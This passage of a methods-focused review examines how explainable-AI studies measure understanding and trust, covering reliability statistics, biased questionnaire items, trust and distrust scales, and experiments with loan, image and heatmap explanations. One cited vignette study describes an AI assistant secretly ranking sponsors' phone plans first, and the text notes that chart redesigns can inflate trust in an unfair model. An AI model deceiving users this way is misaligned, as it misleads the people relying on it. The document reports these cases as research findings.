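alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. With an average correlation of 0.5, three items give an alpha of 0.75 and eight give 0.89, so researchers can improve a mediocre alpha by adding more items of the same quality. They commonly treat an alpha above 0.7 as acceptable and one above 0.8 as very good.

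A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing. A scale could have four items about how easy the loan chart is to read and four about how useful it is. If items correlate at 0.8 within each group and at zero between groups, alpha for all eight items is still 0.81. A high alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures the right thing. Eight statements about whether the colours are attractive could have an excellent alpha without measuring understanding.

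Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and call the scale's consistency excellent. They also report an average correlation between items of 0.71, which would normally give an alpha of about 0.95, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. It is also unclear whose answers they analysed, because they report the figures right after the 35 experts' votes and before the test with volunteers. If the figures come from the votes, they show how consistently experts judged the items to be necessary rather than how consistently users rate an explanation.

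The fake-review study shows another limit of alpha. Scales with respectable alphas can still be barely distinguishable from each other. In the study, 166 people compared a written explanation with highlighted words, using separate scales for understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort. The alphas ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, but after allowing for measurement error, understandability correlated with satisfaction at 0.99 and with trust at 0.97.

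The most likely reason is a halo effect, in which a general good impression influences every specific judgement. The format would have encouraged this, because participants saw both explanations side by side and said which was better on each item, so someone who liked the written one could favour it every time. This matters because the prompt for the written explanations was designed to mirror how people spot fake reviews, not the classifier's internal logic. People could sincerely say that such an explanation made the AI's decision process more transparent without having learned anything about that process.

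### How people use the answer boxes

Some items are impossible to answer accurately because they combine two statements. Survey researchers call these double-barrelled items. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) tested explanations of loan decisions on 15 people, and one item combined "The tool is very reliable" with "I can count on it to be correct all the time". One of the study's two models was right about 90 per cent of the time, so a participant who judged it correctly would agree with the first statement and disagree with the second. "The chart is clear and useful" has the same problem.

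Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they see. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, someone who ticks "I agree somewhat" for every item gets 32 out of 40. This habit also raises alpha, because it makes answers to different items more alike. Researchers traditionally counter it by including some items for which agreement is unfavourable. Hoffman and colleagues had one, about irrelevant details, but dropped it because many of the experts found it confusing. PREVis has negatively worded items, but they can't reveal the habit because agreeing with them is still favourable, as when someone agrees that a chart isn't messy. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by offering specific answers, such as "very hard to read" to "very easy to read", instead of levels of agreement.

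Averaging the ratings also treats the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", although the answer options show only an order. Suppose ten people rate each of two charts. All ten agree that chart A is easy to read. For chart B, six strongly agree and four are neutral. If neutral, agree and strongly agree are scored 3, 4 and 5, chart B has the higher average, 4.2 to 4. But if moving from neutral to agreement takes twice as much improvement as moving from agreement to strong agreement, the scores should be 3, 5 and 6. Chart A then has the higher average, 5 to 4.8.

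Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke showed in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) that treating ordered categories as equally spaced can produce false differences, hide real ones, or reverse their direction. They recommend ordinal models, which estimate the chance of each answer without assuming equal spacing.

### What 128 people's ratings can support

Truss and colleagues relied on ratings alone, but they ran enough checks to show how much such ratings can support. Their 128 participants saw each of the seven visuals twice, once alone and once with a text about it written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Half saw the visuals without text first. Each time, participants rated whether they understood how the model being explained worked and whether they trusted its prediction, using one item for each.

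| | Visual alone | Visual with text |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding, average | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Perceived trust, average | 3.76 | 4.01 |
| Median for both | 4 | 4 |
| Middle half of ratings for both | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |

The text raised average ratings of perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, both highly significant. The medians stayed at 4, which doesn't contradict the averages, because a small shift in ratings can leave the median of a five-point scale unchanged. But the effect was modest for most people. The median participant's average rating of understanding rose by 0.14, equivalent to rating one of the seven visuals one point higher. About a quarter of participants gave lower ratings of understanding with the text than without it.

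The result holds in an ordinal model, which doesn't assume that the steps on the rating scale are equal. In that model, the text multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.89 for understanding and 1.61 for trust.

Participants might also have been trying to please the researchers, since anyone who sees the same chart with and without a helpful paragraph can guess which version is supposed to do better. Truss and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the first seven ratings from each person, when nobody had yet seen both versions. The gain in understanding was still 0.35, which is reassuring. The gain in trust fell to 0.10 and was no longer significant. The original 0.26 is well within the new estimate's wide margin of error, but the evidence that the text increased trust depends on ratings people gave when they could compare the two versions.

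A ceiling effect may explain some of the differences between visuals, because people who have already ticked 5 cannot report an improvement. The text helped least with the visual that had the highest ratings, where rated understanding rose by 0.19. It helped most with a heatmap of a circuit board, where rated understanding rose by 0.53 from 3.37. Harder visuals may well also benefit more from a text.

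The circuit-board result is also strange because most participants can't have read the whole text. It was about 200 words long, which would take most people most of a minute to read, but the median time on the page was 15 seconds, including the time to enter the ratings. That was slightly less than for the heatmap alone. Some participants may have found the sentence they needed, such as the one explaining that yellow marks the regions with the most influence. Others may have felt better informed because an explanation was there. Distinguishing these groups would take more than ratings, such as a question about what the colours mean.

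### Does understanding explain the trust?

Truss and colleagues also argue that the text increased trust by increasing perceived understanding. They support this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the text's effect on trust came through perceived understanding.

When the text was present, people's ratings rose by an average of 0.35 points for understanding and 0.26 points for trust. People whose average understanding rating rose by one point more than other people's tended to have an average trust rating that rose by 0.68 points more. Multiplying 0.35 by 0.68 gives about 0.24, which accounts for nearly all of the gain in trust. The remaining 0.02 points were indistinguishable from zero.

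The arithmetic is correct, but the analysis relates two self-reports from the same page. If some participants liked the text or wanted to be agreeable, both ratings would rise and produce the same pattern. With the analysis reversed, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that changes in trust would account for about 0.22 of the 0.35-point gain in understanding. That is a less complete account than the original, but random error in the ratings could easily produce the difference, and the data can't show which change came first.

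Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't establish a cause, because they measured perceived understanding without separately manipulating it. They also say that a logical-sounding text could have created an illusion of understanding, which would fit their findings as well as real understanding would. They recommend adding comprehension checks and error-detection tasks in high-stakes settings.

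Their helpfulness ratings also call for caution. People who found the explanations more helpful gave higher ratings of understanding and trust overall, but these ratings rose no more than other people's when the text appeared. Helpfulness ratings may therefore have reflected a general tendency to give high ratings more than how much the text helped. A researcher who collected only helpfulness ratings might have concluded that the text helped these people most.

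### When ratings are worth collecting

Ratings are good for finding displays that confuse people. In the study by Truss and colleagues, a beeswarm plot got the lowest rating for understanding, 3.11, when the displays were shown without the text. A designer can see that this plot should be improved first without knowing exactly what 3.11 means. Low ratings are easier to interpret than high ones because people can easily think they understand a chart when they don't, but those who say they are lost usually have a reason. PREVis can help locate the problem, and a comment box can reveal details that no scale covers.

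Ratings of usefulness can also be an early sign of whether people will use a chart. A loan officer who thinks it wastes time will probably stop opening it, even if they could answer every question about it. For this purpose, the raters should be people who do the job and have tried the chart on realistic cases. Their answers are only predictions, so a lender should later check how often officers open the chart.

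Sometimes researchers want to know about the user's experience itself. Only the user can report how tiring or frustrating a chart is, and people seem able to separate this from their general impression. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, mental effort was the only scale that correlated weakly with the others (0.21 to 0.35).

Ratings can also help designers choose between displays that people understand equally well. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) found in *Features of Explainability* that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, although the two led to similarly accurate predictions. A lender choosing between two such displays could reasonably pick the one its officers prefer, as long as it doesn't make them trust the score more than they should.

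## What do ratings of trust and trustworthiness measure?

If a loan officer strongly agrees with "I trust the system", the lender can't tell whether the officer trusts the chart, the score, the model or the company that built it. A high rating also isn't necessarily good, because the model may not deserve the trust.

### Trust in what?

Most research on trust in AI uses a definition by John Lee and Katrina See, according to Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. On this definition, trust is an attitude: the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. A loan officer can hold this attitude towards several things at once:

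| Statement | What the officer is rating | A reason to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I trust this chart | The visual | It combines several inputs into one bar |
| I trust this score of 54 | One prediction | The applicant has just changed career |
| I trust this model | The model's scores in general | It does badly with self-employed people |
| I trust the company that built this | The makers | It earns a fee for every loan |

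Users' ratings of trust in a chart can differ from their ratings of trust in the model it explains. For example, if a chart accurately shows the model taking points off women's scores, users have good reason to trust the chart but not the model.

Reliance differs from all four because it is behaviour. An officer relies on the score by letting it affect the decision. Officers may distrust a model but still rely on it because the bank requires it or because they have forty applications to get through. They may also trust a model but not rely on it, if the rules require them to assess each applicant independently. Rong and colleagues found that many studies measure "observed trust" by how often people agree with the AI's decisions. This agreement rate is closer to a measure of reliance, which needs its own tests.

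Trustworthiness is a property of the model being trusted. A lender can find out whether its loan model is trustworthy only by checking the model's scores against whether borrowers repaid and comparing its errors across groups of applicants. If 90 per cent of loan officers agree that the model is trustworthy, the lender has learned only what the officers think. Trust is calibrated when it matches the model's trustworthiness. People tend to misuse a model they trust too much and to leave a good one unused if they trust it too little.

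### How wording picks the target

Researchers often choose the target of a trust rating by changing one noun in the questionnaire. The most widely used trust scale has items about "the system", which Scharowski and colleagues changed to "the AI". They cite an estimate that more than half of publications using the scale alter its items.

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, reworded trust items to refer to "the explanation". Of their 196 participants, 96 saw only accuracy figures for image classifiers, and the other 100 also saw a visual that maps which images a classifier is unsure about. Both groups rated items such as "I can trust this explanation". Some items made little sense after the change, such as "I mistrust the decisions of the explanation" (in English translation), because explanations don't make decisions.

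The two groups' trust ratings were about the same. The group with the visual gave slightly higher ratings of mistrust, a difference the paper calls statistically significant although its p-value was 0.070. Both ratings are about the explanations, so someone who thought the classifier was excellent but the map was baffling would have given low trust ratings.

Another problem is that some trust scores add up items about different targets. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in a loan model with five items. Two were about how much participants trusted the model to decide on a loan, for themselves and for other people. The other three were about whether the model was accurate, whether participants trusted the data behind it, and whether "computer models can be trusted to make human decisions". A chart of one applicant's score contains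 no information about the quality of the training data, and it is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of computers in general. Including those last two items probably makes the total less sensitive to the chart.

Researchers can make sure participants all rate the same thing by naming the target in every item and telling them what the name refers to. "I trust the model's scores for applicants like these" is clumsier than "I trust the system", but it specifies what to rate.

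### The main scales

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used trust scale, which they designed for automated systems in general. They looked for clusters among words that people associate with trust in machines and wrote 12 items from the results. People rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five items are about distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are about trust, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system".

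McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale with short stories about AI systems. In one story, an AI assistant had helped the reader choose a phone plan. Some of the 270 participants read that the plan had worked out well, and others read that it had poor reception and too little data. Average trust was 5.03 in the first group and 3.38 in the second. In a study of honesty, another 270 people read that the assistant had either ranked plans by quality or put sponsors' plans at the top without saying so. Average trust was 5.09 for the honest assistant and 2.83 for the dishonest one.

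Ratings of familiarity correlated weakly with the rest of the scale, at 0.33 to 0.39, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for "I can trust the system". An officer can be very familiar with a model because it keeps making mistakes, so the weak correlation isn't surprising.

Twelve items are too many to repeat after every loan application, so McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version. It keeps the items on how confident people feel in the AI, how reliable they think it is, and whether they can trust it. None of these is about honesty, but ratings still fell from 5.30 to 2.92 when the assistant favoured its sponsors.

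Trust ratings also predicted whether people intended to use the system. Together with a few other variables, they accounted for at least 70 per cent of the variation in intentions. But people rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" just after rating their trust in the same imaginary system, so both sets of ratings may largely reflect the same attitude. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions.

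Hoffman and colleagues, who developed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, also proposed an eight-item trust scale for explainable AI. It draws on earlier questionnaires, including one about cruise control. The double-barrelled item in Sunny's loan study ("very reliable" and "correct all the time") comes from this scale. Another item is about whether the tool works quickly, which matters for usefulness but has little to do with whether a loan score is right.

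Warren and colleagues used Hoffman's trust scale in their study of an app that judges whether someone is over the drink-drive limit. Out of 40 points, average trust was 26.2 among people who saw counterfactual explanations, 23.1 among those who saw no explanation, and 20.2 among those who saw causal ones. The app was identical for all three groups, so its trustworthiness can't explain the six-point gap between the two kinds of explanation. The small difference in how well those two groups predicted the app's decisions can't explain the gap either.

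Newer scales are for AI specifically, and often for chatbots:

- *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) used an 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues. That study found two groups of items, one about whether the AI works well and one about whether it is honest and means well. Honesty and good intentions correlated at 0.97, so people hardly distinguished them.
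- *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found four groups: emotional trust, competence, good intentions and honesty, and perceived risk.
- *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) began with 14 items from five areas, and a pilot suggested three groups.

The number of groups depends partly on what researchers ask. If they include items about warmth, they may find that warmth is a component of trust. One of the five areas in the Chinese study was transparency, including whether the AI explains its outputs. If a trust scale has items like that, adding an explanation visual could raise the score even if people trusted the AI no more than before.

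### Is distrust just low trust?

Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the scores on the five distrust items, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all 12 items.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one behaving well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said, for example, that the sky is brown, and the bad car approached a pedestrian crossing without seeming to slow down. People rated the chatbot and the car they saw on Jian's scale.

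Treating trust and distrust as two factors fitted the ratings much better than treating them as one. A common measure of misfit fell from 0.157 to 0.103, which was still above the researchers' limit of 0.06, though the two-factor version met their other two targets. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, with a misfit of 0.09.

Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 in the study by Scharowski and colleagues. This figure may overstate how closely the two are linked, because it combines ratings of good and bad systems, and people trust bad systems less and distrust them more. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests a correlation of about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

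The wording of the items alone could also explain the two factors, as both research teams acknowledge. All seven trust items are favourable to the AI and all five distrust items are unfavourable, and some people respond differently to unfavourable statements whatever the topic. Scharowski and colleagues point out that trust was more closely related to positive emotions and distrust to negative ones, but they also measured emotions with positive and negative words, so the same response habit could have contributed. A better test would add items such as "I am not confident in the AI". If these grouped with the distrust items, the wording would be the likely cause.

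The practical advice is easier to settle. McGrath and colleagues still average all 12 items, partly because the answers are so consistent, but high consistency doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, and a simple case shows why. A new officer with no opinion of the loan model might give every item a 2. An experienced officer who has seen it do very well with salaried applicants and very badly with self-employed ones might give every item a 6. After reversing the distrust items, their averages are 3.7 and 4.3, which makes two very different people look almost the same. Separate scores would distinguish them. (They wouldn't distinguish the experienced officer from someone who ticked 6 all the way down without reading, so researchers still need attention checks.)

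### When a higher rating is bad news

Many studies treat an increase in trust as evidence that an explanation works, which makes sense only if people trusted the model too little before. If the model is unfair or inaccurate, a good explanation should reveal the problem, and trust should fall. Scharowski and colleagues credit this argument to Jacovi and colleagues, who said that explanations should increase trust in trustworthy AI or distrust in untrustworthy AI. Rong and colleagues reason similarly that an effective explanation may raise or lower people's ratings of a model's fairness, depending on how fair the model is.

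A study can test for this by varying the model as well as the visual. Suppose a lender has a fair model that ignores the applicant's sex and an unfair one that is identical except that it takes 8 points off every woman's score. If half of past applicants were women, a woman's chart for the unfair model will have a bar of −4 for sex, because the bar compares her 8-point loss with the average applicant's loss of 4. Her other bars are the same as before: +18 for income, −12 for debt, −6 for the missed payment and +4 for time in job.

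Chart A has a bar for every input, including sex, whose bar has zero length under the fair model. Chart B shows the three longest bars and adds up the rest as "other". For this woman, "other" consists of +4 for time in job and −4 for sex. These sum to zero, so Chart B doesn't show the penalty for sex.

The researchers randomly assign 200 loan officers to four equal groups. Each group sees one chart for several applicants to one model, then rates its trust in that model from 1 to 7:

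| | Fair model | Unfair model | Average of both | Drop in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart A | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Chart B | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.2 |

Officers who saw chart A trusted the unfair model much less than the other model, while those who saw chart B trusted the two almost equally. A researcher who looked only at the averages would miss this and recommend chart B. The researcher should report the difference between the two drops in trust, which is 1.4 points. Estimating this difference precisely requires a fairly large study. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.3, similar to those in the study by Scharowski and colleagues, the margin of error with 50 people per group is about 0.7 points either way.

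Chart A may also have a drawback. In the table, officers trusted the fair model 0.6 points less with chart A than with chart B, perhaps because some saw the word "sex" on the chart and suspected discrimination without noticing that the bar was empty. The ratings can show whether trust moves in the right direction, but not whether 4.8 is too low, since no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to the right amount of trust in a particular model.

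### Two early attempts at the right comparison

In *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021), de Bie, Lucic and Haned tested whether a visual could help people judge individual forecasts of a retailer's sales. The visual had a vertical axis for each input, such as floor space and advertising, and another for sales. A red line joined the new store's values, and blue lines did the same for the most similar stores in the training data. If the red line was far from the blue ones, the prediction was less trustworthy.

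The participants were 41 data scientists and analysts at the company. When they compared pairs of plots, 93 to 98 per cent chose the more trustworthy prediction. When they saw single plots and had to explain in writing why the prediction was or wasn't trustworthy, 68 to 83 per cent gave the right reason.

They also rated the visual:

| Statement about the visual | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
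| It is satisfying, and I understand what it is showing | 87.8% | 4.9% |
| It lets me judge when to trust the prediction | 87.8% | 7.3% |
| It shows me how accurate the prediction is | 63.4% | 29.3% |
| It gives me all I need to assess trustworthiness | 34.1% | 43.9% |

The top and bottom rows are compatible because people can understand a plot and still know that it doesn't give them enough information. For example, if a new store is much larger than the ones most like it, an analyst needs to know about retail to say whether the forecast is too low, so the analysts who wanted more information were probably right.

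Those who agreed that the visual showed accuracy had less support for their view. De Bie and colleagues defined trustworthiness as how well a prediction fits the training data, and marked the answers using this definition. In 117 tests on different models and datasets, their trustworthiness score had an average correlation of −0.56 with the size of the error, but in a few tests the correlation was close to zero. The 93 to 98 per cent result therefore shows that people could see what counts as trustworthy under this definition, not that they could spot wrong forecasts.

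Newen and colleagues also had all 196 participants rate two image classifiers from their accuracy figures alone. Participants gave significantly better ratings to the one that was more accurate on the measure meant to show how well it performs on new images. The 100 people in the visual group then compared maps for two other classifiers with identical accuracy. They trusted the one that was uncertain mainly about badly written digits, as it should be, more than the one with the opposite pattern.

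But the sensible classifier was also unsure about far fewer images. Of the 85 people who gave a reason for their decision, 36 mentioned the number of certain or uncertain images, and 29 mentioned whether the labels on individual images made sense. People who go by the number alone would also trust a classifier that is always certain, even when it is wrong. Nobody rated this pair without the maps, so the study can't show how much of the difference was due to them.

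### "Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?"

Kaufman and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Their model recommended whether to approve loans using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. It was very unfair, approving 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women in a test set. Each participant saw explanations for seven scenarios, one of which compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different decisions.

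In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six existing visuals. They answered questions about the model's decision and which inputs had influenced it, judged whether the model was biased, and rated their trust:

| Visual | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (bar chart) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall (a running total) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot (one divided bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
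| ELI5 (coloured table) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles (what-if curves) | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood more tended to trust the model less, with a correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to perceived bias. In their mediation analysis, each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Once they controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had almost no relationship with trust.

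Most of the pattern in the table comes from the difference between two groups of visuals. The four that directly show each input's influence had high comprehension and lower trust, while the two that leave people to work it out had lower comprehension and higher trust. Among those first four, comprehension and trust have no clear relationship. The comprehension questions also suited some visuals better than others. Asking which input had the most predictive power puts what-if curves at a disadvantage because, as the researchers acknowledge, they aren't designed to show this.

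The other 380 people took part in three experiments, which give stronger evidence because each changed something and compared the results. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit numbers to the what-if curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Redesigning the visual to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

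(The comparison for the first experiment reused the people who had seen the ordinary curves.)

The fairer model is the most important test because it shows that trust followed the quality of the model. The effect was much smaller than in the study of the phone-plan assistant, where dishonesty lowered trust by about 2.5 standard deviations. But participants in that study read explicitly that the assistant had favoured its sponsors, whereas participants in this one had to discover the unfairness from a few charts. The fairer model was also slightly less accurate, at 79 per cent compared with 81, and one of the five trust items was about accuracy. The model's fairness justified a higher total trust score but its accuracy did not, which is another reason to report such items separately.

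The redesign is more worrying because it raised trust by nearly half as much as making the model fairer did, without any change to the model. One version added what-if curves that appeared when people moved the mouse over an input, and the other removed the axes to keep the display simple. People trusted the model more with the busier version. A company could use the same method to make an unfair model look better, and a study that treated higher trust as success would count this as an improvement.

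Unlike in the example of charts A and B, Kaufman and colleagues didn't test two visuals with both models, so it isn't known whether the redesign makes people worse at telling a fair model from an unfair one or just raises their trust in both. Some participants also thought the fairer model was discriminatory simply because its inputs included age and sex.

What people expected for their own loan applications seems to have mattered more than the charts. Those who expected the model to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them, trusted it 1.26 standard deviations more, almost three times the effect of making the model fairer. This is a correlation, and people who already trusted the model may have been more likely to call its refusals correct. Still, a lender that tests a chart only on people with good incomes and no debts could get high trust ratings for almost any model.

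## Do people who say they understand score better?

If people could judge their own understanding, researchers could ask for a rating and skip the task questions. Suppose four loan officers rate their understanding of the loan model at 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, then get 1, 2, 3 and 4 of eight task questions right. They are probably all overconfident, since even the best officer missed half the questions. But the officers with higher ratings also scored higher, so the lender could still use the ratings to decide who needs training. If the scores were 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, the averages would be the same, but a lender who relied on the ratings would train the wrong people.

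Researchers usually look for overconfidence by checking whether people rate their understanding lower after a test. Whether people who claim to understand more also score higher is a separate question, which requires correlating ratings with scores.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants studied examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to learn a seven-point scale, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an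 expert's explanation. They gave lower ratings when they rated themselves again. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One likely cause is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that people don't know exactly what a complete explanation would include, so they don't notice what theirs leaves out. The loan chart could easily encourage both mistakes, because it lists four inputs with a number for each but doesn't show how the model combines them.

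People may also answer an easier question than the one asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. A loan officer who agrees with "I understand how the model works" may similarly mean, perhaps correctly, that they know how to use it.

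Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Some of the fall in ratings may therefore reflect general modesty rather than a reassessment of the specific thing people explained.

### A test with loan requests

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted this procedure for feature attributions. Participants played private lenders on an invented website. A table listed 16 loan requests and a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Red cells marked values that raised the estimate and blue cells marked values that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. Participants could see the exact SHAP value by hovering over a cell, load more requests, or make up a borrower and see the model's prediction.

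The researchers tested 107 people online and another 40 on video calls with a moderator. Participants:

1. studied 16 predictions without explanations for five minutes (online group only)
2. explored the explanations for up to ten minutes
3. wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions
4. answered eight questions about what the model would predict
5. saw how many they had got right, along with the model's predictions and the explanations for them.

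After each step, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the inputs, and a 7 meant knowing the effects of individual values and how they interact.

| Average rating after | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions alone | 4.33 | |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing about the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering the questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
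| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made people feel they understood more. Writing about the model then lowered the moderated group's ratings, much as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. The online group spent less time on every task and didn't lower its ratings significantly until it saw its results. Its final average was below the 4.33 it gave before seeing any explanations.

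On the eight questions, the online group averaged 2.66 right answers and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people without technical training overestimate what they learn about a model from explanations of single predictions. They suggest building a similar exercise into explanation tools so that users can find gaps in their understanding.

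The drop can't be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It mainly occurs when researchers select people for their extreme results, and here everyone rated themselves again. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* does attribute part of the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which unskilled people overrate their skills, to regression to the mean.

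The size of the last drop is harder to interpret, because participants had just read their scores, such as three out of eight. Some questions also required more understanding than a high rating did. Someone who knew which inputs mattered most deserved a 4, but could easily choose the wrong one of five risk bands. Participants missed by 1.07 bands on average with a moderator and 1.22 online, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something. The falling averages don't show whether the people who rated themselves highest at the start also scored highest.

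### Explanations with nothing in them

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared useful explanations with deliberately empty ones. They used text instead of charts, and a task that few people know how to do: choosing the age at which someone should claim Social Security, the US state pension. Claiming later means larger but fewer monthly payments.

The 189 participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age to claim after each answer. A third got no explanation. Another third got "placebic" explanations, which sounded informative but added nothing, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. The rest got "actionable" explanations, for example that this person would live a long time and so should wait for larger payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

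In the test, the actionable group missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, the group without explanations by 2.87, and the placebic group, whose explanations were empty, by 3.05. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group on both error and bonus. It also earned a significantly larger bonus than the group without explanations, but its error wasn't significantly smaller (p = 0.073). The placebic group did no better than the group without explanations.

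Participants then rated their experience on three scales, each with three items:

| Scale | Actionable group's lead over placebic group, in standard deviations | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the AI agent | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction with the practice | 0.23 | −0.39 |
| How much the explanations helped | 0.30 | −0.32 |

Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying. They showed this only for satisfaction with the agent, and two of the three items on that scale are about enjoyment. On the other two scales, they could establish neither a difference nor equality. The actionable group scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on the test, by a rough calculation from the published averages. That group may also have rated its explanations as more helpful, but with a lead only half as large, and 63 people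 per group are too few to be sure.

People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings on two of the scales, but they may have based those ratings on their results, since participants had already seen their error and bonus after every test answer. Someone who knows they did badly is unlikely to agree that "The practice section prepared me well for the test section". To find out whether people can judge their own understanding, researchers should collect the ratings before showing participants any results.

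### Heatmaps in the wrong place

An explanation can also contain wrong information. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment in which 200 people looked at jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The researchers had generated the curves themselves, so they knew the rule. Every curve contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked the stretch that decided the class, but people had to look at the curve to see whether that stretch was a peak or a valley.

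One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the heatmaps so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the highlighted stretch was correct. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answer for 20 more.

| Heatmap correct | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
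| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with heatmaps that were 70 per cent correct than with those that were 100 per cent correct, but not substantially lower at 55 per cent than at 70. The researchers suggest a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent. The comparison between 100 and 85 was inconclusive: accuracy at 85 could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 points lower to 2 points higher. The evidence for a threshold is weaker than it looks, because people who saw the 70 per cent heatmaps already scored so close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing that worse heatmaps could hardly lower their accuracy.

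Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some people worked out how to predict the AI. Of the 51 people shown these heatmaps, 23 got at least 80 per cent of their predictions right, while many of the others stayed near 50 per cent. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, nobody got more than 75 per cent right.

Ratings fell much less. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the 70 and 55 per cent heatmaps, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, which is about 38 people. Many of them may have sincerely believed they understood, because a shifted heatmap could draw attention to something else, such as a general upward trend, and give them a coherent idea of the wrong rule.

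Among participants who saw fully correct heatmaps, five ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were near zero. The researchers also split the group with correct heatmaps by score. The correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 people who predicted well and −0.15 to 0.10 among the other 28. The researchers concluded that ratings correlated with performance only when the explanations were fully correct and the participant had learned to predict the AI. If so, ratings are least informative about people who have not learned to predict the AI, whom a designer most needs to identify.

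That conclusion needs to be tested in another study. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and the results from splitting people by score are especially uncertain. With 23 people, a correlation of 0.3 has a margin of error from about −0.1 to 0.6. Splitting people by score also reduces the variation in scores within each half, which weakens any correlation.

### Competence and usefulness

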